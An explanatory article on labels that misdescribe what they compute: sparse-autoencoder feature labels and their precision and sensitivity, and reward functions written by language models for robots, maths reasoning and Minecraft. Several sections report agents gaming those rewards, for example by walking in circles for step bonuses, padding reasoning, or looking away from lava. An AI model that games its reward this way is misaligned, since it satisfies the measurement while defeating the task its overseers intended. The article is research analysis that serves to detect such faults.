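# When a feature's name does not match what it computes

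## What a label claims and how a mismatch is measured

People who build and check AI systems work with many numbers, nearly all of which have names, or labels, in ordinary language, such as "politeness", "legal terms" or "accuracy". Each number comes from a formula, a piece of code or the weights of a neural network, and changing its label would not change its value. Few people have time to go back to the formula, so they mostly act on the label. For example, they reward a chatbot for its "politeness" score or search a model for its "deception" feature. Checking a label means finding out whether the words describe the number.

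Suppose a programmer writes a function called `politeness` that counts how many times the word "please" occurs in a message. The label is "politeness", and the computed quantity is the number the function returns for a given input. "Could you please send the file?" gets 1, "Please, please stop writing to me" gets 2, and "Thank you so much, whenever it suits you" gets 0. A mismatch is a difference between what the label describes and the computed quantity, on inputs that matter for the use in question.

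The condition about use matters because the same function can match its name well enough for one purpose and badly for another. A company might run the function on old request forms, all written in the same formal English, and find that the count separates curt requests from courteous ones well enough. If the company then trains a chatbot to score highly on the function, the chatbot can learn to write "please" forty times in a row. None of the old forms looked like that, but the function now has to score such messages, so it has a serious mismatch even though its code hasn't changed.

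Reward terms, metrics and features get their labels in different ways. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and a program scores the results. The score is often a sum of several named terms, and the person or language model that writes the program picks the names, typically before the system has done anything. A metric is a formula that grades a system's outputs. Its designers name it, and later users get the name with a software library or a table column, often without looking at the formula. A feature inside a neural network gets its label after training, which produces a number that nobody chose to mean anything. Someone then looks at the texts on which that number is high and writes down what they seem to have in common.

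This makes features the hardest of these to check. Anyone who doubts `politeness` can open the file and read it. A feature also computes a definite quantity, but it consists of thousands of weights, and a person learns nothing from reading them.

### How a feature gets its label

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Individual entries, or neurons, are hard to name because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions in the space of activations. To separate these directions, they use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small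 network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set.

An SAE has two halves. In the notation of *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), an audit of such features on multiple-choice questions, the encoder computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z .$$

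Here $x$ is the list of $d$ activations for one token, and $z$ is a new list of $m$ numbers, with $m$ often far larger than $d$. The function $\sigma$ turns negative values into zero, so every entry of $z$ is zero or positive. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what the SAE learns. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active on that token. The decoder adds up the directions in those proportions to get $\hat{x}$, an approximate copy of $x$. Training minimises

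$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 ,$$

where the left-hand part penalises a bad copy and the right-hand part, the sum of the entries of $z$, penalises using many features at once. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance. The resulting lists are very sparse: in the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with, fewer than 60 features were active at a time, in some cases out of 131,000.

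For a single feature the encoder comes down to one line,

$$z_i = \sigma\big(w_i\cdot(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_i\big),$$

where $w_i$ is row $i$ of the encoder matrix and $b_i$ is entry $i$ of $b_{\text{enc}}$. That is the whole of the computed quantity: a weighted sum of activations with a cut-off. No term in the training objective refers to a concept, let alone to an English word for one. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, make the same point about the objective. It rewards faithful copying and sparsity, and whether the features line up with any structure a researcher has in mind is a separate question with separate tests.

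Row $i$ of the encoder determines when the feature fires. Column $i$ of the decoder determines what the feature adds to the copy of the activations, and so what changes if someone turns the feature up. Cunningham and colleagues mostly forced the two to be identical, partly because they expected the directions that detect and define a feature to be much the same, and partly to avoid having to say which one they were interpreting. In an SAE with separate matrices, as in the equations above, the two can differ, so a label might describe when a feature fires but not what it adds, or the reverse.

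At this point the feature has only a serial number. Labelling by hand is practical for a few dozen features but not for a hundred thousand, so researchers use a language model. The method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI, who applied it to ordinary neurons before SAEs were in common use. They had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what each neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 responds to. OpenAI's announcement of the work, which has the same title, reports that there were 307,200 neurons and that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Cunningham and colleagues adapted the procedure to SAE features as follows.

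1. Take a fragment of 64 tokens from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Run the model on every fragment and record the feature's activation on every token.
2. Rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
3. Rank the fragments by activation and keep the top 20.
4. Show five of the 20 to GPT-4, with the number for each token, and ask it to suggest when the feature fires.
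5. Keep the answer as the label. (A further round, in which another model tries to predict activations from the label alone, gives the label a score.)

Examples of the resulting labels are "legal terms and court case references" and "parts of individual names, especially last names". GPT-4 gave a less tidy label to one of the first five features in the dictionary, describing it as the number 5, with moderate to low activation for personal names and some nouns. A database that stored only "the number 5" would have omitted the names and nouns.

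The labelling model sees five fragments of 64 tokens, or 320 tokens out of the 3.2 million in the sweep. That is one token in ten thousand, all from fragments at the top of the feature's range. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes, report that Bills and colleagues found strongly activating examples more effective for writing explanations than random ones. Most units are also inactive most of the time, so a random sample may contain nothing to explain. But a labelling model that sees only the most extreme cases is liable to describe only those cases.

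Feature 62551 in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was given a label that fits its top three examples but not the lower-ranked ones. The forum post *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* describes how a labelling model produced the label from the feature's five strongest examples. The top three were about making money on Redbubble, a site that prints designs to order, and the label described the word "Redbubble" and function words in instructions for using the site. The fourth example looked like the question page of a shop selling honey. Further down the ranking were the release note for a bug fix and then an encyclopedia-style article about an Indian forest bandit. The post covers only 40 features, and its scoring may have been at fault as well as its labels, so it is weak evidence of how common such cases are.

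Paulo and colleagues collected activations over 10 million tokens and used Llama 3.1 70B to label the features. For each feature, they gave the model 40 examples of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked. At that rate, a million labels cost about $200. When they used only the top-activating examples, the labels were concise and specific but didn't cover the weaker activations. Examples spread evenly over the whole activation range produced labels that covered more but were sometimes too broad to capture anything meaningful. A label's wording therefore depends partly on how the examples were sampled, which someone looking up the label later usually won't see.

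### McDermott's wishful mnemonics

The worry that names mislead the people who use them goes back at least to April 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott published the essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" in the newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI. One of the bad habits he ridiculed, and admitted to sharing, was what he called the wishful mnemonic. Paine (2009), a blog post with the same title, explains that a wishful mnemonic names a piece of code after what the programmer would like it to do, which may not be what it does.

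*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes a passage in which McDermott imagines a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND". By choosing that name, the researcher assumes what he needed to show, and McDermott warns that he "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself." McDermott proposes calling the loop "G0034" instead, then seeing whether the researcher can convince anyone, himself included, that it implements some part of understanding.

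The test is quick to apply to the function at the start. If we rename `politeness` to `G0034` and give the code to a colleague, they will report that it counts the word "please". They are unlikely to say that it measures politeness, because only the name suggested that.

SAE features go through McDermott's test in reverse. They start with a meaningless name, feature 62551 in place of his G0034, and the labelling procedure then gives them a persuasive one. Nobody needs to have wanted the feature to be about Redbubble. The labelling model is instructed to find a pattern, and a reader looking for a pattern in five examples will generally find one. The persuasive name therefore comes from the request for a short description, rather than from the programmer's wishes as in McDermott's case.

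*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* points out that the names of evaluations can also differ from what they measure. Researchers name benchmarks after the skill they hope to test, such as question answering (Stanford's SQuAD), reading comprehension (RACE) or general language understanding (GLUE). When programs overtook the human scores on these, headline writers took the names at face value and announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the tests covered only narrow versions of the named skills, and many of them let a program score well through statistical shortcuts.

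Renaming a feature G0034 removes an unearned reason to believe its label, but it doesn't measure whether the label is accurate. Two people can look at the same list of texts on which the feature fires and still disagree about whether "legal terms" is right, nearly right or wrong. To settle the disagreement, they have to state the label as a claim that evidence could refute.

### Turning a label into a claim

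Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's description as a hypothesis about its behaviour and grade the support for it. Support is weak when the label rests only on selected activating examples, as every label does when first produced by the procedure above. Support is moderate once the label predicts the feature's activation on unseen texts, both where it should fire and where it should not. It is stronger once the label correctly excludes hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, and distinguishes the feature from similar features.

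Before running such a test, researchers have to say exactly what the label means, because a few English words can be ambiguous. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) observe in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that "the explanations often need their own explanations". In their example, the label "years between 2000 and 2003", it is unclear whether 2000 and 2003 are included and whether the phrase "the year before 2002" counts. They replaced the label with a finite list of strings that included both endpoints, and restated the claim to say that, for every input in a given test set, the neuron's activation is above zero if and only if the input is on the list. They also put strings such as "pizza" and "$5.75" in the test set to give the claim a chance to fail.

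Whether a label matches its feature can depend on the activation threshold that counts as firing. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature whose strong activations fall almost entirely on apostrophes, while some of its weak activations fall on other punctuation. "Apostrophes" is therefore a good description of the feature above some activation level, but a looser one if any value above zero counts as firing. However, a high threshold also excludes the apostrophes on which the feature fires weakly.

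Any statement about when a feature fires also refers to a particular body of text. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B never fired in 10 million tokens of one web collection. On a different collection, closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. Likewise, a label that holds on web pages may not hold on computer code or chatbot conversations.

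A label can describe what triggers a feature or what the feature does to the model's output. "Apostrophes" can mean that apostrophes trigger the feature, or that the feature causes something to do with apostrophes in what the model writes next. When Cunningham and colleagues removed their apostrophe feature from the running model, the main result was a drop in the model's tendency to continue with "s", as in "let's". Knowing a feature's trigger may not be enough to identify its effect. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or advancing a count of sentences. Some features have an effect that is easy to name and a trigger that is not. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, although no simple description covers the texts that trigger it. Lamsiyah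 and colleagues call the two kinds of description input-oriented and output-oriented. A bare label rarely shows which kind it is, but labels from the standard procedure are input-oriented, because the labelling model is given only texts that trigger the feature.

### Precision and sensitivity

Once the concept, the threshold, the inputs and the side are fixed, a claim about triggers can fail in two ways. The feature can fire where the concept is absent, or stay silent where the concept is present. Two proportions keep track of this:

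$$\text{precision} = P(\text{concept present}\mid\text{feature fires})$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature fires}\mid\text{concept present})$$

Precision is how often the concept named by the label is present when the feature fires. Sensitivity is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. Someone who uses the feature as an alarm needs high precision to avoid false alarms and high sensitivity to avoid missing cases.

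An example from EleutherAI, an AI research group, shows how a label's wording affects the two. A feature fires on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". In a hypothetical text, "stop" occurs 1,000 times, including 60 times after "don't" and 40 times after "won't", so the feature fires 100 times. In what follows, the feature stays the same and only its label changes.

| Label | Precision | Sensitivity |
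|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 100/100 = 1.0 | 100/1,000 = 0.1 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60/100 = 0.6 | 60/60 = 1.0 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100/100 = 1.0 | 100/100 = 1.0 |

A label that is too broad lowers sensitivity, because the feature doesn't fire on much of the text the label covers. A label that is too narrow, like the Redbubble label, lowers precision, because the feature also fires on text the label leaves out. The label "apostrophes" is too broad. Cunningham and colleagues found that the feature doesn't fire on many apostrophes, and that separate features cover contexts such as "I'll" and "don't".

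Many papers swap these terms, so a reader moving between papers can easily draw the opposite conclusion from the same result. EleutherAI describes the broad label as having high recall (another word for sensitivity) and low precision because it treats the label as the predictor and the feature's firing as the thing to predict. Its precision is the share of inputs matching the label on which the feature fires, which is sensitivity as defined above. Huang and colleagues use the terms the same way when they report a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 for 300 neuron explanations, sampled from the best-scoring ones that Bills and colleagues had produced. Under the definitions used here, sensitivity is 0.64 because the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fitted their labels, and precision is 0.50 because only half of the inputs on which they fired fitted the labels. Paulo and colleagues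 write that labels from top examples have lower sensitivity, meaning that they miss many activating texts, which here counts as low precision.

A neuron can both fail to fire on text that fits its label and fire on text that does not. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, a neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday but not on "Thursday" in another sentence, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Finding both kinds of error takes two samples. To estimate sensitivity, Huang and colleagues had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. To estimate precision, they searched a large corpus for passages on which the neuron fired and checked whether each one fitted the label. The second sample cannot be used to estimate sensitivity, however large it is, because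 it leaves out passages on which the neuron did not fire.

### Prevalence

Precision has a further property that catches people out. It depends on how common the concept is in the data, its prevalence, and so it can collapse when a feature moves from a test set to real use even though the feature behaves exactly as before. Write $s$ for sensitivity, $f$ for the false-positive rate (the share of inputs without the concept on which the feature fires anyway) and $p$ for prevalence. The firing inputs consist of a fraction $sp$ that have the concept and a fraction $f(1-p)$ that do not, so

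$$\text{precision} = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)} .$$

Take a feature with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, which sounds respectable. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| Prevalence of the concept | Firings with the concept | Firings without it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 0.018 |

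The label looks excellent on a test set that is half positive and half negative, but when only one input in a thousand has the concept, more than 98 of every 100 firings are false alarms. The bottom row is more realistic for oversight, because the things an overseer would most like to detect, such as a model deceiving its user, are presumably rare in ordinary traffic.

Precision in that row would reach one half only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.0009, and small tests cannot establish a rate that low. Suppose a tester tries 100 texts without the concept and the feature does not activate on any of them. The usual 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is still about 0.03, which at a prevalence of one in a thousand is compatible with a precision of about 0.03. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the negatives in the test resemble the negatives in use.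 If the negatives in use include many near misses, the false-positive rate will be higher.

Prevalence also depends on the unit of counting. A concept that occurs on one token in a thousand appears in about 23% of 256-token passages, if its occurrences are independent. The same feature can therefore have very different precision for passages and for tokens, and readers cannot interpret either figure well without knowing which unit it uses.

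A false-positive rate of 0.05 is plausible for a feature that fires often, but most SAE features fire rarely. Paulo and colleagues put the share of relevant contexts that activate a typical feature at less than 0.01%, so such a feature cannot produce false positives on one text in twenty. Its rarity instead limits its sensitivity, which is at most the firing rate divided by the concept's prevalence, because the feature cannot fire on more texts with the concept than it fires on in total. If it fires on one text in ten thousand and its label names something present in one text in a thousand, it misses at least nine cases out of ten.

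## Checking reward code written by language models against its names

The code for a reward term is often about twenty lines of Python, so it is easy to read. But when a language model writes it, the model also picks the names and writes the comments, and a person may not look at any of it unless training goes wrong.

### How a language model comes to write a reward

A robot hand that earns a reward only for finishing its task may never finish it by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Programmers therefore add terms that pay for partial progress, a practice called reward shaping. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal. Their system, Eureka, hands the trial and error to a language model:

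1. Give GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment, without any existing reward, and a short description of the task.
2. Ask for 16 reward programs, and train an agent on each one that runs.
3. Score the agents on a separate measure of task success, and keep the program whose agent did best.
4. Return that program to GPT-4 with a summary of how each named term changed during training, and ask for 16 new versions.

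Five rounds of this produced rewards that beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 robot tasks. The names matter inside the loop because each program has to return its terms in a dictionary, under names such as `rotation_reward`, and the summary lists the values under those names. GPT-4 also gets the code back, so it could in principle detect a wrong name.

Ma and colleagues call the resulting rewards "white-box", in contrast to methods in which a neural network outputs only a score. That is the safety argument for reward code in brief: people can read a program before they train anything on it. However, a quick reading can go wrong, as one of the paper's own examples shows. It is a reward for a simulated hand that turns an object towards a target orientation. One term has the name `angular_velocity_penalty`, and the total reward subtracts 0.2 times its value, so a reader would expect it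 to grow as the object spins faster. Writing $v$ for the speed of rotation, the printed code computes

$$\text{penalty}(v) = \begin{cases} e^{-5(v-0.5)} & \text{if } v > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold, but it falls to 0.08 at $v=1$ and 0.0006 at $v=2$. The hand is therefore penalized for spinning the object a little too fast and hardly at all for spinning it much too fast. The name, the threshold and the subtraction all look right, but one minus sign inside the exponential is wrong.

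The search did remove one mistake from the same example. In the first version, `distance_reward` was the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. A later version replaced it with a quantity that shrinks with distance. Eureka selects programs by task success alone, so a wrong name or sign survives as long as the agent still scores well.

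### A procedure for checking the name

Checking a reward term against its name takes five steps, and only the last needs any training.

1. Restate the name as a claim that could turn out false, such as "this score is higher when more of the reasoning steps are valid".
2. Go through the code and write down what each line reads. If it reads a field or an action number supplied by the environment, look up what that value means there.
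3. Write some inputs that fit the name but should score badly under the code, and some that score well under the code but don't fit the name.
4. Run the function on them.
5. After training, compare the reward the agent collects with its success on the task, measured separately.

The inputs in step 3 test for the same two errors that precision and sensitivity measure for a feature, but the errors are easier to find here because the code shows where to look. Step 5 instead checks whether the reward is a good incentive. An agent that collects plenty of reward but fails the task shows that it isn't, and this can happen even when the reward's name is accurate.

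### Fifty rewards for grade-school mathematics

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar loop to language models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 wrote 50 reward functions in five rounds of ten. For each function, the researchers trained Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model for 500 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, then tested it on 1,319 further questions. The model had to put its reasoning and its answer in separate marked blocks. The researchers added each new function's score to those of three fixed rewards, two for the format and one for the answer.

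The paper describes the output as "readable Python code that practitioners can audit, modify, and combine". Before training, an automatic screen rejected functions that imported forbidden modules, crashed, or failed to return a list of numbers for dummy inputs. The screen did not check whether a function's code matched its name.

The best-scoring function of the 50 was `thinking_steps_count`. Despite its name, it counts the non-blank lines in the thinking block. Three or more lines earn 3 points, two lines earn 2, one line earns 1, and an empty or missing block loses 1. Ahmadi and colleagues describe it as counting distinct lines, but the printed code doesn't remove repeats, so the same sentence written on three separate lines earns the full 3 points.

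A function called `step_by_step_accuracy` came fourth. It searches the thinking block for a number, an arithmetic operator and another number, as in "3 * 12", and counts the matches. It also compares the solution block with the correct answer. A correct answer earns 4 points with two or more matches, 3 with one and 2 with none. A wrong answer earns 0 with two or more matches and −1 otherwise. The code doesn't calculate "3 * 12" or check whether the problem calls for multiplying those numbers. It checks only the final answer for accuracy, and it counts text that looks like arithmetic as steps.

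Suppose the question is how many pencils Ana has left if she buys 3 boxes of 12 and gives away 6. The answer is 30. Tracing the two functions by hand on some invented responses gives these scores:

| Thinking block | Solution block | `thinking_steps_count` | `step_by_step_accuracy` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines: "1 + 1 = 2", "5 - 3 = 2", "7 * 2 = 14" | 30 | 3 | 4 |
| Three lines, each "1 + 1 = 5" | 30 | 3 | 4 |
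| Three lines, each "Let me think." | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| One line: "Three dozen is thirty-six, and six fewer is thirty." | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| Two lines: "3 * 12 = 36", "36 - 6 = 30" | 30 pencils | 2 | 0 |

Both functions give the maximum score to irrelevant sums and to false ones. The sound derivation in words gets 1 and 2. The last row shows a smaller fault. The code tries to convert the whole solution block to a number, fails on the word "pencils", and marks a correct answer wrong. The arithmetic pattern also wrongly matches the range in "3-4 days", and it misses "3 × 4" because it accepts only an asterisk as a multiplication sign.

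The name `step_by_step_accuracy` seems to have affected even the paper's own prose, though it could be defended as shorthand. The function does count the steps of a model that normally writes one per line, up to three, and nobody promised that it would grade each step. But while one passage correctly describes the function as detecting arithmetic and checking the answer, another describes it and a companion as evaluating "completeness and step-by-step correctness", which repeats the name even though the paper prints the code. McDermott warned that programmers would mostly mislead themselves in much this way.

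Names also directly affected what the search produced. After each round, Kimi K2 received the names, descriptions and scores of earlier functions, but not their code. If a function called `thinking_has_calc` scored well, Kimi K2 had no way to tell that the function only looked for a bit of arithmetic in the text. Eureka, by contrast, returns the winning program itself. The average F1 score, which combines correctness and readability, still rose slightly in the mathematics search, from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the fifth.

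### Bad names and bad incentives

The trained model reached an F1 of 0.609 with only the three fixed rewards. Three of the 50 generated functions lowered the F1 far below that.

| Function | What it pays for | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| `efficiency_vs_accuracy` | 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of thinking, less for a longer correct one | 0.059 |
| `thinking_no_answer_leak` | −1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the thinking block, +1 if not | 0.105 |
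| `thinking_length_range` | 3 points for 100 to 400 characters of thinking, −1 otherwise | 0.172 |

The names `thinking_length_range` and `efficiency_vs_accuracy` both describe what their functions compute, so checking them against the code would not have revealed a problem with either. `thinking_length_range` rewards a range of lengths, but harder problems need more than 400 characters, so the model learned to stop halfway through. `efficiency_vs_accuracy` trades efficiency against accuracy, and the model trained on it wrote almost nothing in the thinking block, then guessed, and got 1,270 of the 1,319 answers wrong.

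`thinking_no_answer_leak` is the only case where the name makes the problem harder to see. A "leak" suggests that the model has copied an answer it was not supposed to have, but the function penalises any appearance of the answer in the reasoning, including in the last line of a calculation the model did itself. As Ahmadi and colleagues describe it, the function searches for the answer as a string of characters, so if the answer is 3, mentioning 36 in the reasoning would presumably trigger the penalty. The model learned to avoid stating the correct number in its reasoning and then guess.

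The paper attributes all three collapses to harsh penalties that apply whether or not the answer is correct. This explanation fits the two functions that score only the thinking block, but not `efficiency_vs_accuracy`, which gives its bonus only for correct answers. The supplement also gives a better explanation for that function, which is that the large bonus for brevity dominated training before the model could solve many problems.

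### A misnamed reward that helped

Adding `thinking_steps_count`, the function that counts lines, to the fixed rewards raised F1 from 0.609 to 0.787 and the share of correct answers from 44% to 65%. The researchers picked the winner using the same 1,319 questions on which they report results, which inflates its scores somewhat, but a gain of 21 percentage points is too large for that alone to explain.

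Ahmadi and colleagues also recognized that a reward for three lines could encourage padding, so they checked for it. The trained model averaged 6.13 lines per thinking block, about twice what it needed for the full score. Correct responses averaged 6.47 lines and incorrect ones 5.51. Arithmetic appeared on 63% of the lines in correct responses and 51% in incorrect ones. They argue that if the model were padding with empty lines, the two groups would look alike or the incorrect responses would have more lines.

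The conclusion is reasonable, but the test is weaker than it sounds. The function discards blank lines before it counts, so only filler text could earn reward as padding. The arithmetic figures are evidence against the plainest filler, such as "Let me think." repeated three times, but irrelevant sums would still pass. The audit also gives no line count for the model trained on the fixed rewards alone, so it can't show whether the new reward made the thinking blocks longer. The researchers say that subtler exploits remain possible.

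The training method offers a further reason why the mismatch did little damage. For each question the model writes four answers, and the method compares their total rewards $r_1,\dots,r_4$ with one another:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} .$$

Training makes answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all four answers have at least three lines, each gets the same 3 points from `thinking_steps_count`. The mean also rises by 3, so the term doesn't affect $\hat{A}_i$. After training, at least nine in ten responses on the test questions had three lines or more. The reward therefore probably taught the model to set out its work early in training and then mostly stopped having an effect, leaving the answer check as the main influence. A version that gave points for every extra line, without a limit, would have kept favoring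 longer responses.

### Comparing code with its stated intent

*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) generates reward code for agents that play the video game Minecraft, and checks the code's meaning as part of that process. GPT-4 writes the code and must begin with comments that explain its design. A second use of GPT-4, called the Reward Critic, then checks whether the code matches those comments, meets the format rules and takes the facts of the game into account. If it finds a fault, the code goes back for revision, up to three times.

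The paper illustrates the critic's purpose with an agent that keeps dying in lava while searching for diamonds. The reward writer adds a penalty for lava, but without a critic, the new code may call the block "magma" when the game calls it "lava". The comment is right and the code runs without an error, but the agent doesn't learn to avoid lava properly. Step 2 of the procedure would find this mistake only if the person checking looks up the game's list of block names.

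In the diamond search, adding the critic raised the success rate from 35.1% to 40.5%. In a fuller version of the system, where GPT-4 also analyzed the agent's failures, the critic raised it from 43.1% to 45.2%. These gains are modest, and because the critic also removes syntax errors, it is unclear how much of them came from catching errors of meaning. A critic that is a language model may also be misled by a wrong name.

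The same project shows a more basic limit of checking code against its comments. One revision penalised the agent when lava stayed in its field of view. The agent learned to look up or down to avoid seeing the lava, and it could no longer explore properly. A comment reading "penalise lava in view" would have matched that code, but the reason for the penalty was the danger of lava, which the code did not measure. Li and colleagues' system detected the problem from the agent's behaviour after training, and the next revision restricted where the agent could point its view.

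### How often the meaning goes wrong

The nearest thing to a count of such errors comes from Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards for 13 simulated tasks, nine of them in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds where an agent might have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They then took 49 reward functions and sorted them by their main fault:

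- 23 were cases of reward flooding, where small payments at every step drown out the reward for finishing the task.
- 17 misunderstood the environment or its programming interface.
- 9 were rare or mixed cases, including one whose bonuses were too small to matter.

The 17 functions come closest to a mismatch between name and code. In MiniGrid an action is a number, with 0 for turning left and 2 for moving forward. Some functions treated the numbers as directions of travel, and others read fields that the environment doesn't provide. A line meant to reward a step to the right can then reward something else. A reader can't detect this from the function alone and needs to check the environment's documentation.

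Flooding is mostly an incentive problem. In one task, a function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect the reward and succeeded at the task about 5% of the time. A name like `forward_step_bonus` would have described that term accurately, so checking the name against the code would not have caught the problem.

All 49 functions had gone through a round of repair, so the sample leaves out those that worked at the first attempt, and 17 out of 49 is not the rate at which language models misname or misunderstand rewards. Wang and colleagues also sorted the functions themselves. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with them on 35 of the 49, including all 17 misunderstandings. The papers on Eureka, Auto MC-Reward and the mathematics rewards don't give a general rate of misnamed reward terms either.

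Two functions that Wang and colleagues print in full show how a name can fail to match what the code computes without anyone noticing. Both come from DoorKey-8×8, a task with a key, a locked door and a goal. The first draft sets a variable called `goal_reached` to false and never changes it. As a result, a penalty for taking too long, which is supposed to apply only while the goal is unreached, applies even if the goal has been reached. This probably does little harm, since reaching the goal ends the attempt.

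The final version has a block of code under a comment about "room-aware progress". The block records the furthest column the agent has reached, before and after opening the door, but no line uses this record to change the reward. The paper lists this tracking among the key improvements and says that it guides exploration, but the tracking cannot affect the agent in the code as printed. The agent trained with this function succeeded 99% of the time, so something else must explain its success, such as no longer rewarding the agent for every step it holds the key. Deleting the block and running the function again on the same inputs would have shown that the rewards don't change.

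### Repairs, and a misnamed alarm

The repairs worked well on some tasks. After a short trial run, Haiku received a message with its own code, the success rate, the average reward, a list of common faults to avoid, and a warning if an automatic test had detected a particular fault. It could revise the code up to three times. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the message to find out which ones helped. The table shows average success rates on DoorKey-8×8 and on KeyCorridor, another task with a locked door.

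| How the reward came about | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No added reward | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One attempt by the language model | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revisions guided by numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revisions guided by numbers and the list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revisions guided by numbers, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The fixed list seems to account for much of the effect, and one of its entries explains what the action numbers mean. The experiment could not show whether the specific warnings added anything, because it had about ten runs per condition and the results varied widely.

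One of those warnings is itself a case of a label that doesn't match its computed quantity. It reads "REWARD HACKING DETECTED", which suggests that the system has caught an agent collecting reward without doing the task. The computed quantity is a rule with two thresholds:

$$\text{mean reward} > 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{success rate} < 0.2 .$$

That test is sensible, though rough, in a grid world, where an attempt either succeeds or fails. Wang and colleagues also applied it to simulated robots that learn to run or hop. Those tasks have no definition of success, so the software always recorded a success rate of zero, while the mean reward was around 2,000. The warning therefore appeared in every round, however well the robot moved. Haiku treated the warning as correct and kept removing useful parts of the reward.

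It is harder to tell how much this fault hurt performance. On HalfCheetah, the running task, the version with the misfiring rule averaged a return of 2,040, compared with 2,190 for a single attempt with no revisions and 2,215 after the researchers replaced the rule. Returns varied by several hundred points between runs, so these differences could be due to chance. The fault is easy to find by tracing the rule's two inputs, because one of them is constant on these tasks.

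### When the meaning is right and the agent plays no better

Sometimes there is no reward code to read because a language model supplies the scores directly. Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LocusRL* using Connect Four, where players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. The language model GLM-5.3-Flash scored 9,954 moves in advance. During training, the agent received the stored score whenever it made one of those moves in exactly the same position.

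To check what the scores meant, the researchers compared them with the output of a rule-based program that works out each move's immediate consequences. A good move should have a positive score, a blunder a negative one, and a neutral move a score near zero. The scores and the program agreed in direction for 7,942 of the 9,954 entries, or 79.79%. The disagreements included 556 avoidable blunders with positive scores, about 16% of all avoidable blunders in the set.

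The rule-based program was readable, but it also had a misnamed flag. It set `blocked` whenever a player dropped a piece into a column where the opponent was about to win, without checking whether the opponent could still win afterwards. If the opponent threatened to win in two columns, filling one of them counted as a block even though the game was still lost. The language model's scores, though opaque, helped to expose the mistake. A person reviewing ten of the disputed cases found two in which the program had rewarded a useless block, while the language model had correctly given the move −0.9. After Luan and colleagues corrected the rule, 149 moves that had counted as required blocks were counted as losing positions.

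The stored scores were mostly right in direction, but they did not make the agent play better. When the researchers tested conventional agents from ten training runs under the same conditions, those trained with the stored scores won 133 of 200 games, as did those trained only on each game's final result. One likely reason is that only about 34% of the lookups during training found a stored score. For the rest, the agent learned from the result alone.

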